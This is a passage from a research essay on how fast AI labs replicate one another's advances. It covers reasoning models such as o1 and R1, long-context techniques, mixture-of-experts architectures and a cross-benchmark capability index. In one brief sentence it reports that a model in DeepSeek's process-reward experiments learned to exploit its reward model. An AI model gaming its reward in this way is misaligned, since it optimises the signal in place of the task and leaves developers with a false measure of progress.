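OpenAI's announcement described a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" that taught the model to use its chain of thought productively. On 4 October 2024 three contributors to o1 gave a public talk, also called *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), and discussed how reinforcement learning had led the model to break problems into parts and correct its errors. But OpenAI did not publish the training recipe. On the day of the release, Willison pointed out in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (2024) that OpenAI also hid the model's reasoning from users.

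Many of those who tried to copy o1 guessed that it relied on search. This was reasonable, because AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had combined reinforcement learning with Monte Carlo tree search, and people close to o1 encouraged the comparison. The introduction to Sequoia Capital's podcast interview with three o1 researchers, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, described o1 as the most general combination so far of language models with "AlphaGo-style deep reinforcement learning".

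DeepSeek also tried this approach. Its researchers split answers into small parts, explored different continuations of each and trained a second model to estimate which were worth pursuing. But a language model has far more possible continuations at each point than a board game has moves. When the researchers capped the number they explored, the search could get stuck on a mediocre solution. The second model was also hard to train well enough to guide the first.

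Process reward models failed for other reasons. DeepSeek found it hard to define what counted as one step in general reasoning, and harder to judge whether a given step was right. The model being trained also learned to exploit the reward model. DeepSeek added that its failures did not rule out building a good reasoning model with either approach.

Interconnects reported that, by January 2025, attempts to replicate o1 had moved strongly away from explicit search. These false starts show that rivals did not learn the method from the release. They had to rule out plausible alternatives by experiment, which took skill and compute. The release may even have delayed some of them, if the comparison with AlphaGo encouraged them to try search first. But it gave everyone a reason to keep going when an approach failed, because they knew that some approach worked.

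### Whether DeepSeek would have got there alone

Mark Chen, one of OpenAI's research leaders, gave the strongest testimony that DeepSeek's work was independent. In late January 2025 he congratulated DeepSeek and said its paper showed that it had independently found some of the core ideas OpenAI had found on the way to o1. Because OpenAI has kept o1's method secret, his statement is also some of the best evidence that R1 replicated part of that method as well as o1's capability. Chen could compare DeepSeek's paper with OpenAI's internal work, and he had little to gain by praising a competitor, although his remark also reminded people that OpenAI had been first.

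But by "independently", Chen could mean that a team worked out the details for itself after seeing that o1 worked. That would not be independent in the sense that the argument from fast replication requires. *Kimi k1.5* cites OpenAI's 2024 work where it introduces the idea of training long reasoning with reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek was almost certainly already working on something similar when OpenAI released o1-preview. It had been using GRPO on math problems since at least February 2024, and it had a working preview 69 days after o1-preview. A lab that had to invent its algorithm, build the software, collect tens of thousands of problems and find a suitable model would have struggled to finish in ten weeks. Nobody outside the lab knows whether DeepSeek was already letting its models write very long answers and rewarding only the result, or made that change after seeing o1.

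An experiment by DeepSeek shows that reinforcement learning can work without a rival's reasoning to imitate. The researchers applied it to a 7-billion-parameter math model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1 was public, to be sure that the model's training data contained no text from reasoning models. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose to 22.3 percent, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. The experiment does not show that DeepSeek would have thought of the method without o1, because the August date applies to Alibaba's model and not to DeepSeek's idea. It also leaves open whether o1's outputs helped to train R1, as some people have alleged.

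Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has passed on a second-hand account that points the other way, from a source he called credible but did not name. According to this source, OpenAI had the improvements behind o1 for some time before releasing them. Its employees believed that other leading companies had already worked out something similar, but those companies were well behind, so the release helped rivals much more than OpenAI had expected.

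If the report is right, the short lag before rivals matched o1 is misleading, because they would have taken much longer without OpenAI's example. It would also mean that rumours alone were not enough to make rivals race to build such a model. Willison noted that o1 had been rumoured under the code name "strawberry", yet by this account the leading rivals had still not matched it. In September they could see the scores and try the model themselves, so the project no longer looked like a gamble.

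The report warrants some caution. A source close to OpenAI would know what its employees believed, but might know much less about its rivals' progress. The rivals it refers to may have been OpenAI's large American competitors and not DeepSeek, which was the first to announce a match. The report also gives no figure for how long OpenAI had held the method or how far behind the others were.

Chen and Greenblatt's source could both be right, since DeepSeek may have found the core ideas through its own experiments but done so much sooner because of o1. In the simple race between equal labs, the counterfactual delay is the lag multiplied by k, the factor by which the release sped up the others. With a lag of 130 days, the delay after o1-preview would have been about four months if the release made no difference, nearly nine months if it doubled the others' speed and about 21 months if it made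 them five times faster. Any time OpenAI kept the method secret would add to its lead over the others. Cottier's estimate for DeepMind after GPT-3 implied a k of about 2. The long list of published ingredients makes a similar figure plausible here, while Greenblatt's report, if accurate, would be evidence for a higher one.

Interconnects took R1 as confirmation that new technical recipes don't usually protect a leader for long, because "the motivation of a proof of concept or leaks" spreads the knowledge. This is a good argument that leads don't last, but it explains fast replication by the spread of information rather than an abundance of ideas.

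### Cheap gains at the start of a method

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offered another explanation in January 2025. He argued that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that no company had yet spent much on it. At that stage, even a small budget buys a large improvement, so any company with a strong pretrained model can produce a good reasoning model cheaply. Several companies may then have similarly good models for a while. Amodei expected that as the leaders spent more, each further gain would cost more and fewer companies would be able to keep up.

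DeepSeek's results fit the first half of this argument. Interconnects observed that R1-Zero's accuracy still seemed to be rising when training stopped, as one would expect early in a method's growth. It also noted that R1-Zero trained for thousands of steps, while its author's own work on open models had typically used hundreds, and about 50 for the largest models. So DeepSeek had trained for many more steps than most published research had tried, without running out of easy improvement.

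Later experiments suggest one reason why the first gains came so easily. According to *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024*, researchers at Sea AI Lab found that several pretrained models already corrected themselves before any reinforcement learning, and that the training only made them do it more often. A team at Tsinghua University found that the training helped models reach correct solutions more reliably but did not extend the range of problems they could solve. On one of Alibaba's math models, even random rewards raised the score on a standard test by 21 percent, compared with 29 percent for rewards for correct answers. If the ability was largely present in the pretrained model, every lab with a good pretrained model already had most of what it needed to build a reasoning model in September 2024.

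That would make the episode better evidence about labs than about researchers. The labs that followed within 130 days had already done pretraining, which had cost far more and taken far longer than the step that o1 added. They still needed to know that the extra step was worth taking, which they learned from o1.

Amodei had an interest in the second half of his argument. He made it while calling for tighter controls on chip exports to China, and those controls matter more if matching the leaders soon takes a great deal of compute. Anthropic was also a follower in reasoning models, since it released its own a month after R1. But his argument can be tested against later releases. If he was right, labs with few chips should have taken longer than 130 days to match the reasoning models that came after o1.

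## Long-context methods

A reasoning model that writes 30,000 tokens about a problem must be able to read them back. A model's context window is the most text it can process at once, measured in tokens. LLaMA, which Meta released in early 2023, had a window of 2,048 tokens, or about three pages. A year later, Google announced a model with a window of a million tokens. On three occasions between 2023 and 2025, a pair of groups working on longer windows published similar results at nearly the same time. Their papers contain some evidence of whether they worked independently.

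### Why long texts are hard

For each token, attention computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The software multiplies the token's query by the key of every earlier token to get weights, then uses them to average the values. A text of 1,000 tokens has about half a million pairs to compare, and one of 2,000 has about two million, so doubling the length quadruples the work. *Native Sparse Attention* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) estimates that attention takes up 70 to 80 percent of the running time when a model writes with 64,000 tokens in its window.

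Attention also doesn't account for word order unless the network encodes each token's position. LLaMA and many other open models do this with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Jianlin Su and colleagues introduced in 2021. RoPE groups the numbers in a query or key into pairs, treats each pair as an arrow, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Only the difference between two tokens' rotation angles affects their comparison, so position influences the result only through how far apart the tokens are.

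The arrows turn at different speeds. In the smallest LLaMA model, the fastest turns about 57 degrees per token, while the slowest would need about 54,000 tokens for one full turn. The slowest arrow turns only about 14 degrees in the 2,048-token training window, so training includes no larger angles for that arrow. In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) measured LLaMA's perplexity beyond that window. Perplexity is a score for how uncertain a model is about the next token, and a perplexity of 7 is like choosing among seven equally likely options. LLaMA's rose from about 7 at 2,048 tokens to more than 1,000 at 4,096, which is no better than an untrained model's.

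### Position interpolation and YaRN

Chen's team at Meta first tried the obvious remedy, which was to train LLaMA further on longer texts. After more than 10,000 batches, the window the model could actually use had grown only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens. The team then rescaled the positions instead:

new position = old position × (trained length / desired length)

To stretch a window from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, the software multiplies every position by a quarter. Position 8,000 becomes 2,000, and position 8,001 becomes 2,000.25. Every token then falls within the range used in the model's original training. The model has to adapt to fractional positions, but this is easy because the angles change smoothly. After 1,000 steps of further training, the smallest LLaMA had a perplexity of 6.95 at 8,192 tokens, slightly better than the original model's 7.20 at 2,048.

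Just before Chen and colleagues at Meta released their paper, they learned that a hobbyist using the name kaiokendev had described the same idea in a blog post and extended LLaMA's context window to about 8,000 tokens. They added a note calling the post concurrent work, but the hobbyist had published first, and people on Reddit and GitHub had already taken up the idea. A copy of Meta's paper on Hugging Face dates its second version to 28 June 2023.

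The two methods match down to the formula, and were very probably developed independently. Meta's team had tested four model sizes on up to 128 chips and proved a theorem about why the method works. It could hardly have done all that in the short time after reading a blog post. Since kaiokendev is a pseudonym, outsiders can't rule out a personal connection, but nothing suggests one.

Both parties built on RoPE and LLaMA, and LLaMA had been available for only about four months, which helps explain why they finished so close together. If Meta's researchers had never had the idea, the field would have lost almost no time. The hobbyist's success also counts against pool scarcity, at least for advances of this kind, because the pool evidently included people outside the labs. But the change takes about one line of code, and anyone with a few chips could test it on an open model, so this case is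 weak evidence about ideas that need a large training run to test.

Interpolation has a drawback, which is that it slows every arrow equally. At a factor of four, the fastest turns 14 degrees per token instead of 57, so the model finds it harder to tell neighbouring tokens apart. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, reported that models began to degrade beyond a factor of about eight, although Meta had found perplexity still improving at sixteen. Their remedy, also called YaRN, treats the arrows differently:

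- arrows that make more than 32 full turns within the trained window keep their speed;
- arrows that make less than one full turn slow down by the whole factor;
- arrows in between slow down by an intermediate amount.

YaRN also adjusts how sharply the attention weights favour the best matches. It extended Llama 2's context window from 4,096 tokens to about 128,000 with 600 steps of training.

YaRN openly built on interpolation, so it was not a replication, but much of the work again took place outside the frontier labs. EleutherAI traces YaRN's earlier stages to Reddit posts and a GitHub pull request. Alibaba's Qwen 7B used one of these intermediate methods. Meta's Code Llama used a method that Peng and colleagues identify as another of them under a different name, which Meta may have found separately or borrowed. DeepSeek later used YaRN to lengthen the context windows of its experimental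 models. Ideas about position encoding therefore moved freely between hobbyists and labs without anyone having to change employer.

### A million tokens in February 2024

Better position codes do not make a million tokens fit on one chip. Liu, Zaharia and Abbeel (2023), in *Ring Attention with Blockwise Transformers for Near-Infinite Context*, calculated that processing 100 million tokens takes more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory even in a modest network, when a chip typically has less than 100. Their method, developed at UC Berkeley and published in October 2023, divides the text among many chips. With eight chips and a million tokens, it works like this:

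1. Each chip takes 125,000 tokens and computes their queries, keys and values.
2. It compares its queries with its own keys. Meanwhile, it sends a copy of its keys and values to the next chip in the ring and receives a set from the previous one.
3. It compares its queries with the set that has just arrived, passes that set on, and repeats.
4. After eight rounds, every chip has processed every set of keys and values.

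The sets can arrive in any order without changing the result, which is the same as on a single enormous chip. If each comparison takes longer than each transfer, the transfers add no time. Earlier researchers had also arranged chips in a ring, but their chips lost time waiting for data. With Ring Attention, the team could train a 7-billion-parameter model on 32 chips with texts of up to about 4 million tokens, compared with 128,000 before. The method divides the memory load among the chips but doesn't reduce the arithmetic, which still quadruples each time the text doubles in length.

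Two models that could handle a million tokens appeared four months later. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2024) described Berkeley's Large World Model in *World Model on Million-Length Video And Language With Blockwise RingAttention*. The team took Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and trained it on books in five stages, increasing the length from 32,000 tokens to a million. They used Ring Attention to divide the texts and adapted Code Llama's change to RoPE to handle the positions. Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro on 15 February. According to Pichai and Hassabis in *Our next-generation model*, it had a standard window of 128,000 tokens, offered selected customers a million, and had handled 10 million in research.

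The Berkeley paper calls Gemini 1.5 concurrent work, and the dates support this, since neither group could have waited for the other's announcement and then trained its own model within the month. However, the two models are only known to match in context length. Stratechery's *Gemini 1.5 and Google's Nature* noted that Google had not explained how it made the model, and named Ring Attention as one promising approach. Google's researchers could have read about Ring Attention in October. The Berkeley team had also run experiments on chips lent by Google, and its paper thanks two developers of JAX, Google's software for programming them. Such contacts are routine and don't show that Google used the method, but they leave no good reason to count the two models as independent discoveries of the same thing.

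Google's own account, *What is a long context window?* (Gartenberg, 2024), gives some credit to individuals. In it, the researcher Nikolay Savinov recalls that the plan was to reach 128,000 tokens and that he suggested a million to set an ambitious bar. The article also credits Pranav Shyam's early explorations with steering the later research. It is a company blog post, and it doesn't say how long the team would have taken without either of them. Still, Savinov's suggestion was a decision about what to attempt, the kind of judgement that the bidders of 2025 hoped to buy.

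The larger labs did not follow quickly. OpenAI released its first model with a million-token window, GPT-4.1, in April 2025, 14 months after Google's announcement. OpenAI knew throughout that time that such a window was possible, and one way of training for it was public. So an existence proof and a published method are not always enough for fast replication.

Cost was probably part of the reason. Google described the full window as computationally intensive, and Savinov said that 10 million tokens came close to the "thermal limit" of its chips. The Ring Attention team had stopped one experiment at 512,000 tokens because of its cloud budget. Engineers later brought the cost down. Yang, Yang and colleagues, in *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference*, used variants of Ring Attention to run a 405-billion-parameter model on a million tokens in 77 seconds. Weak demand may also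 have mattered. Machel Reid, another member of Google's team, said his first question on seeing a million tokens was, "What do you even use this for?" As with Meta's late copy of GPT-3, the long lag may show only that rivals saw little reason to hurry.

### Two sparse-attention papers in one month

Sparse attention reduces the amount of arithmetic by comparing each token with only part of the earlier text. Most earlier versions were applied to models already trained with full attention, which tended to reduce accuracy. In February 2025, DeepSeek and Moonshot each published a version that models could also use during training. *MoBA* (Lu, Jiang et al., 2025), which describes Moonshot's method, is dated 18 February, within days of DeepSeek's paper on NSA.

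Both methods divide the earlier text into blocks, score each block against the current query and read only the highest-scoring ones in full. They differ in how they score the blocks and in what else they read.

| | NSA (DeepSeek) | MoBA (Moonshot) |
|---|---|---|
| How it scores a block | Compares the query with summaries that a small trained network produces | Compares the query with the plain average of the block's keys |
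| Blocks it reads in full | 16 blocks of 64 tokens | 3 blocks of 512 tokens, including the current one |
| What else it reads | Summaries of all the earlier text, and the last 512 tokens | Nothing |
| Items read per query in a text of 32,768 tokens | 3,584 | Up to 1,536 |
| Extra parameters | Some | None |

With 65,536 tokens in the window, NSA reads 4,096 summaries, 1,024 tokens from the chosen blocks and 512 recent tokens. These 5,632 items are about a twelfth of what full attention reads. DeepSeek trained two 27-billion-parameter models, identical except for their attention, and the NSA model averaged slightly higher on general tests (0.456 against 0.443). Moonshot's models, with up to 2.1 billion parameters in this comparison, matched full attention almost exactly on 8,000-token texts. On 32,000-token texts they were slightly worse at predicting the last part, though the gap narrowed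 as the models grew.

The labs agreed on the principle but scored the blocks differently. Yuan and colleagues had tried a scoring rule without trained parameters, taken from an earlier method called Quest, and found that the model learned less well. MoBA's scoring also has no trained parameters, but it uses a different formula. Nine months later, *Optimizing Mixture of Block Attention* (Xiao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reported that smaller blocks improved MoBA, which brought it closer to DeepSeek's design, and that a lack of efficient code had hindered MoBA's adoption. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's papers were therefore not perfect substitutes, because a lab that had only Moonshot's version would have had more work to do.

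Neither lab can have taken the method from the other's paper. When they published, Moonshot was already using MoBA to answer long requests from Kimi's users, and DeepSeek had finished pretraining on about 260 billion tokens. The papers have no authors or university partners in common. The labs may have heard rumours about each other's work, but this is the best example of two frontier labs independently developing similar long-context methods.

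The two labs did know much of the same earlier work. Both papers discuss Quest and several other methods for skipping parts of a text. Lu and colleagues based their way of choosing blocks on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, and they cite DeepSeek's work on those models. Both labs also had the same reason to act, because the long outputs of reasoning models, which each paper mentions, had made attention over long texts much more expensive for everyone serving those models.

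With only one of the two labs, then, the field would still have had a trainable form of sparse attention in February 2025. It is less clear whether it would have had one with neither. Su, who introduced RoPE, co-wrote the MoBA paper, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang, co-wrote the NSA paper. Unlike position interpolation, sparse attention drew on some of the most experienced people in the field, as one would expect if few researchers can do such work.

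### Advertised and usable length

A model that accepts a million tokens may not make good use of them. In the usual test, the model has to find one fact hidden in a long text. Pichai and Hassabis reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro succeeded 99 percent of the time in texts of up to a million tokens. Berkeley's model was also nearly perfect, so a university had matched Google on this test.

The Berkeley model did worse on harder tests. When Liu and colleagues hid two facts in a million tokens and asked for both, its accuracy was 67 percent. With four facts hidden, it was 84 percent when they asked for one and 69 percent when they asked for two. They acknowledged that the model could make better use of the full window. The longest-window version also scored lower than the original Llama 2 on a general knowledge test, with 35 percent against 39. Google's announcement gives no comparable results for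 retrieving several facts at once, so these figures don't show how far apart the two models were.

Advertised context lengths had grown further by 2026. *How LLMs Reach 1 Million Token Context Windows* (Vu, 2026) lists Meta's Llama 4 Scout at 10 million tokens, 78 times the length of Llama 3's window. DeepSeek's report on its V4 models, cited in *DashAttention* (2026), has "million-token context intelligence" in its title and was public by late April 2026, more than two years after Gemini 1.5. Sparse attention had also spread. *LeanSparse* (2026) lists GLM-5, from another Chinese lab, alongside NSA, MoBA and DeepSeek's later models.

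Even these newer models don't always make the best use of the text they can read. The smaller V4 model, V4-Flash, has 21 attention layers that select 512 positions each and 20 that read a heavily compressed version of the text. In tests on 15 sources, *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) found that V4-Flash's accuracy rose from 79.1 to 82.1 percent when the model could specify which parts of the text to use. Measuring a rival's lag only to the day it advertises the same context window can therefore greatly understate how long it takes to match the capability.

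## Mixture-of-experts models

The mixture-of-experts design lets a lab build a much larger model without a matching increase in computation. Moonshot borrowed its way of choosing blocks of text from this design. Google researchers published a working version for language in January 2017. In late 2024, Meta's and Alibaba's best open models still did not use it. By early 2026, nearly every leading open model did, and several had copied the details from DeepSeek.

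### How the router works

Besides attention, each layer of a transformer has a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. In an ordinary model, which researchers call dense, every token passes through the whole feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts model has many smaller feed-forward networks, called experts, in its place. A router, itself a small trained network, scores every expert for each token. Only the k experts with the highest scores do any work, and the layer adds up their outputs:

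output = Σ gateᵢ(x) · expertᵢ(x), summed over the top k experts

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the token, and gateᵢ(x) is the weight the router gives to expert i. Suppose a layer has four experts, the router scores them 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and k is 2. The software drops the last two and rescales the others to add up to 1, so the output is 0.625 times the first expert's output plus 0.375 times the second's. The experts specialise during training according to syntax and meaning, without being assigned subjects, as Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues found in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), the Google paper that introduced this form of the design.

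DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek later built R1, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them (about 5.5 percent) for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the router picks 8 of 256 experts (about 3 percent) in each mixture-of-experts layer. The overall share is higher because every token also passes through one shared expert in each of those layers, the attention layers, and three dense layers at the start.

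A dense model of the same size would need about 18 times as much arithmetic per token, but this overstates the saving because the dense model would probably also perform better. A fairer comparison holds performance fixed. In *DeepSeekMoE* (2024), DeepSeek reported that a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters performed about as well as its dense model with 7 billion, with about 40 percent of the computation. The design saves no memory, since the chips must hold all the experts in case a token needs them.

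### Why these models are hard to train

Without something to balance the load, a router sends nearly all inputs to the same few experts. Shazeer and colleagues explained that this imbalance reinforces itself, because those experts get more training and improve faster, so the router selects them even more often. The other experts take up memory and learn almost nothing.

The usual remedy is a penalty during training. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, used this one:

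penalty = α · N · Σ fᵢ · Pᵢ

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives that expert, and α is a small constant, set to 0.01 in the experiments. If four experts share the work evenly, every fᵢ and Pᵢ is 0.25 and the penalty is α. If one expert gets every token with certainty, the penalty is 4α. Training lowers the penalty by spreading tokens more evenly across the experts.

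But too strong a penalty makes the model worse, because it interferes with sending tokens to the experts that suit them best. DeepSeek-V3 instead relies mainly on adding an adjustable number to each expert's score when ranking the experts, but not when weighting their outputs. After each training step, the software lowers that number by 0.001 for overloaded experts and raises it by 0.001 for underloaded ones. If an underloaded expert trails an overloaded one by 0.02, and their scores don't otherwise change, it overtakes after 11 steps. Researchers were still working on the problem in October 2026, when *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* came out.

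The experts are also on different chips, so tokens must travel to their experts and back at every layer. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight machines and found that moving the tokens took about as long as the arithmetic. It wrote a scheduling program that moves one batch's tokens while the chips compute another batch. It also limited each token to four machines and wrote low-level code that reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication.

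Fedus and colleagues also found that training could break down when they used 16-bit numbers to save time. They fixed this by using 32-bit numbers only inside the router. They attributed the design's slow adoption to its complexity, communication overhead and unstable training, and noted that most chips and software were still designed for dense models.

### From Google's papers to open models

The basic idea dates from 1991, as Shazeer and colleagues acknowledged. They made it work inside a large language model, using only a few experts at a time. Their models had up to 137 billion parameters, when the best published model on one of their benchmarks had 151 million, not counting its vocabulary tables. They also announced a goal of training a trillion-parameter model, which they thought should be possible "by adding more hardware".

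Google spent the next four years developing the design. In *GShard*, Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues (2020) put it into a translation transformer with 600 billion parameters and trained the model in four days on 2,048 of Google's TPU processors. Their best dense model, with 2.3 billion parameters, had taken six weeks to train on the same number of processors and translated less well. In January 2021 Fedus and colleagues simplified the router to choose a single expert per token, scaled the model to a trillion parameters, and released their code and trained models.

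GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and reports that summer described it as a mixture of experts. OpenAI had left the architecture out of its technical report and did not confirm the descriptions. The firm evidence that OpenAI has used the design concerns a later model, gpt-oss-120b, whose parameters it published in August 2025. *Beyond Query Memorization* (2026) lists that model as a mixture of experts. Google disclosed that Gemini 1.5 used the design when it announced the model in February 2024. If the GPT-4 reports were right, OpenAI had solved the engineering well before any open model used the design, and the reports may have encouraged others to try.

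The French company Mistral AI released Mixtral in December 2023. The model uses two of its eight experts for each token, and *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) reports that it beat Meta's dense Llama 2 70B on most benchmarks. *DeepSeekMoE* followed in January 2024 with a design that split the experts into many smaller ones and used some of them for every token. By then DeepSeek had already trained its 16-billion-parameter model and begun work on one with 145 billion, so it almost certainly started before Mixtral's release. The two companies probably worked independently, although both could draw on Google's papers and had probably heard the reports about GPT-4.

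DeepSeek enlarged its design in V2, released in May 2024, and again in V3 that December. On a composite of four benchmarks by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported in *Are Open Models Catching Up*, V3 scored 94.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 95.5. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) concluded that V3's architecture was no "out-of-the-blue breakthrough", because many groups had published on the design during 2024.

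Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, both mixtures of experts, followed in April 2025, four months after DeepSeek-V3. That is a short time to design, test and train a new kind of model, so both companies had probably started before V3 appeared. The largest Qwen3 model also lacked the shared expert that DeepSeek used. Alibaba added one in its next design, Qwen3-Next, and quadrupled the number of experts.

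### Labs that copied DeepSeek's version

Moonshot copied DeepSeek most openly. *Kimi K2* (2025), its report on a model released that July, describes the architecture as "a similar design to DeepSeek-V3" and compares the two in a table. Both models have 61 layers, send each token to eight chosen experts and one shared expert, and use DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention. K2 differs in having 384 experts instead of 256, half as many attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation), and one dense layer at the start instead of three.

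Shaowei Liu, an engineer at Moonshot, explained in a post on the Chinese site Zhihu why the company based K2 on V3's architecture. Before training K2, Moonshot tested many alternatives. Some matched V3's architecture, but none beat it, and Moonshot saw no point in choosing a worse design just to be different. It was already taking two risks, a new training algorithm called Muon and a much larger model, and V3's architecture had already worked at full scale. Liu works on running models and warned that his colleagues might correct what he wrote about training them, but his account is more believable because it doesn't flatter his employer.

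The changes came from Moonshot's own experiments. With the number of active experts fixed at eight, a model with 64 experts needed 1.69 times as much training compute as one with 384 to reach the same accuracy at predicting text. Going back to V3's 128 attention heads would have reduced K2's prediction error by only about 1 percent but increased the computation needed to process a 128,000-token text by 83 percent. So Moonshot had people who could improve the design as well as reproduce it.

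Other labs followed. The table draws mostly on *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026), a machine-learning researcher's comparison of published architectures, and on his *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

| Model | Date | Parameters (used per token) | What it shares with DeepSeek's models | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion (3.1%) | Nearly all of V3's architecture | Moonshot |
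| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 675 billion (6.1%) | V3's architecture, with coarser experts | Raschka |
| Trinity Large (Arcee AI) | January 2026 | 400 billion (3.3%) | Many small experts, though coarser than DeepSeek's | Raschka |
| GLM-5 (z.AI) | February 2026 | 744 billion (5.4%) | Latent attention, sparse attention, and the same numbers of experts as V3 | Raschka |
| Ling 2.5 (Ant Group) | February 2026 | 1 trillion | Latent attention | Raschka |
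| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | Not given | DeepSeek's sparse attention, in 24 of 93 layers | Raschka |

Mistral AI adopted DeepSeek's version of the mixture of experts even though it had released a successful one of its own a year before V3. Its announcement, *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025), describes the model only as "a sparse mixture-of-experts", so the link to V3 rests on Raschka's comparison.

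Developers also drew on work from companies other than DeepSeek. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, compresses the data its experts work on in essentially the same way as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, according to Raschka. The developers of Motif 3 controlled an instability in Muon with a method that Moonshot had published for K2, as *Motif 3* (2026) acknowledges. In South Korea, developers in a national programme to build domestic AI trained a 688-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model from scratch (*A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026)).

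Many teams outside the best-known labs can now train mixture-of-experts models. This is evidence against a shortage of engineers, but not against a shortage of ideas, because most of these teams worked from the same few papers.

### Years from publication, months from a demonstration

The replication lag for this design depends heavily on where one starts counting:

- from Google's 2017 paper to Mixtral, nearly seven years;
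- from the Switch Transformer to Mixtral, nearly three years;
- from DeepSeek-V3 to Kimi K2, about seven months;
- from DeepSeek-V3 to Mistral Large 3, about eleven months.

The first two figures mostly measure how long it took before the design was worth the effort. They can't measure how hard the idea was to find, because anyone could read it. Scale was part of the reason for the delay. The best model on one benchmark in the 2017 paper trained for 47 hours on 32 chips, or about 1,500 chip-hours. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours on much faster chips. Extra experts help most when a lab has enough text to train them all, and Shazeer and colleagues had already pointed out that added capacity matters most for very large datasets.

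But a shortage of compute cannot be the whole explanation, because the design saves compute, so labs with few chips had the most to gain from it. DeepSeek, which trained V3 on 2,048 chips, adopted the design more than a year before Meta used it in Llama. DeepSeek needed engineers who could balance the load across experts and keep the chips busy, and their skill partly made up for its lack of hardware.

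The 2017 version worked inside an older kind of network, and *GShard*, *Switch Transformers* and *DeepSeekMoE* each changed the design, so part of the seven years was spent waiting for further ideas. Only 11 months passed between the *DeepSeekMoE* paper and V3.

Rivals do not quickly copy every successful large model, either. *GShard* had shown a large advantage for the design in 2020, and Fedus and colleagues had released their code. But *GShard* was a translation system, and both projects were built around Google's own chips, which most rivals did not use. V3 was a general-purpose model that nearly matched GPT-4o, ran on Nvidia chips and came with its parameters and a detailed engineering report. Other labs could see that the design worked for the kind of product they sold and how to make it work on their own machines.

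Noam Shazeer was an author of all three Google papers, so he is a natural candidate for an indispensable researcher. His absence might have delayed those papers by years. The delay to the models people actually used could have been much shorter, because the idea was then largely unused outside Google. If the 2017 paper had appeared in 2019 and the engineering had still been ready by 2023, Mixtral could have come out when it did. But the engineering might also have been delayed, since *GShard* and *Switch Transformers* both built on the earlier paper. A long lag between publication and use means that a discovery could have come later without delaying its use, but it doesn't show how much later.

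The seven months between V3 and K2 show only how quickly a capable lab could adapt and train a design that a rival had already tested at full scale. Given Mixtral, Llama 4 and Qwen3, labs would probably have moved to mixture-of-experts models on nearly the same schedule without DeepSeek. Whether they would also have found a design as good as DeepSeek's is harder to judge. Some of Moonshot's alternatives performed as well, so a comparable design may have been within reach, but Moonshot already had V3 as the standard to beat when it tested them.

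## How long leads last, and training on a rival's outputs

A lab that copies one method quickly may still be behind overall, because a frontier model also depends on its data, its size and many smaller choices that labs rarely publish. Scores for whole models show how soon rivals catch up on all of these combined. But a lab can raise its scores by training on another lab's outputs, without learning how that lab's model works.

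### One score from many benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, and it is useful only for models of roughly the right ability. OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, although the second was much better. To compare models across years, Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the formula behind it:

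score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Each model has one capability number, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model's score on a benchmark is σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, a model with a capability of 2 scores 50 percent, and one with 2.5 scores 82 percent. Models with capabilities of 4 and 5 both score above 99 percent, so this benchmark can't be used to distinguish them.

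Only the benchmark scores are known, so software searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit them best. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models scored on different benchmarks can still be compared if other models have scores on both benchmarks. Epoch AI then rescales the capabilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

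Ho and colleagues acknowledged that a single number can't fully describe a model. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, so two labs whose models have equal scores may be good at different things.

The simplest way to convert a gap in points into months is to divide it by the rate of progress. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of 8 points equals about seven months. For its published lags, Epoch AI instead looks up when the leading models were last at the follower's level. It uses this method for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

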